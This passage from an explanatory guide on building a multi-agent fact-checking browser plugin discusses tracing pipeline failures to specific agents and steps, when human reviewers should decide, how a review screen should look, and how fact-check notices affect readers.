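| Full log and replays | 67% | 33% |

Without access to the correct answer, the version with the full log and replays found the right agent 61% of the time and the right step 28% of the time. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Experts didn't always agree either. Their first judgements scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

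The main lesson for builders is to save each agent's input as well as its output. Replays added little in this study, but they may work better in a short pipeline with a fixed order of steps, where the builder already knows each step's correct input.

It is easier to name the right agent than the right step because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a tool can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Knowing that the crawler failed doesn't show whether the error occurred when it fetched, extracted or cut the text, so the log should record these steps separately.

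Faster tools could make it practical to trace every failure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) presents a method that scores the steps in a log without generating text. On an older benchmark, it identified the failed step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

The answer can also depend on how a study assigns responsibility. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame a later checker if it was supposed to catch an earlier error but missed it. In the plugin, no agent has to compare the chunks with the page, so the crawler would be responsible for the bad cut. If the builder assigned that comparison to the judge, the judge would be responsible instead. The builder would still need to repair the crawler, because otherwise every page would depend on the judge catching the crawler's mistakes.

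### When a person should decide

Organizations differ in how much they leave to software. The British charity Full Fact uses its tools to find claims for human experts to examine, and reports that more than 40 fact-checking organizations use them daily. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a stricter policy at Georgetown University, where a person checks every decision a model makes. pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen* presents RealTiCheck as a way to give fact-checkers more time for claims that need expert judgement.

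Caulfield, who argues that AI should now do most of this work, notes that many of his agent's checks reused older fact-checks. He considers that normal, because much of fact-checking means recognising old claims in new forms. Software is well suited to finding such matches, but a match doesn't show whether a page repeats the old claim or corrects it, as the Eastmere article does.

A person should therefore decide in at least these cases:

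- The detector reaches different verdicts on the original text and a translation, or with and without the comments.
- A chunk is missing or fails its signature check, and asking for another copy doesn't help.
- The page contains both a known falsehood and a denial of it.
- The claim is new, and the evidence conflicts or comes from only one origin.
- A wrong verdict could endanger someone's health or falsely accuse a named person.

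These rules could send many pages to reviewers, and Arya and colleagues note that a professional verdict can take hours or days. A browser plugin can't keep a reader waiting that long, so in the meantime it could show a factual notice without its own verdict, such as "This article reports a claim that the water authority denies".

Reviewers should check the detector's warnings and a random sample of pages without warnings. Checking only the warnings would be quicker, but it would miss falsehoods that the detector passed. If five out of six warnings are wrong, reviewers may dismiss them without much thought. Adding a few pages with known answers to the queue would show whether reviewers are still reading carefully.

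A reviewer can't detect a bad cut from the chunk alone. For the Eastmere case, the review screen should show:

- the article as it appeared in a browser, with the chunk highlighted
- the text that the verifier received, with any differences from the original marked
- the matching headline, with a link to the fact-check behind it
- the evidence for and against the claim, with its dates and origins
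- any missing chunks, failed checks or conflicting verdicts

The screen could show the detector's verdict last, so that it is less likely to influence the reviewer's first impression. The reviewer also needs the option to answer that the evidence is insufficient. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, report that professional fact-checkers see a mismatch between automated systems and how they actually work, so a builder should watch reviewers use the screen before finalizing its design.

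Readers need some of the same information. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomized experiment with political headlines. The language model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks could still make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The experiment used an early model, and a clearer notice might have a different effect. A builder can test this by showing notices to readers and asking what they now believe about the reservoir. If they think the water authority lied, the notice has failed, even if the verifier, manager and judge all agree.
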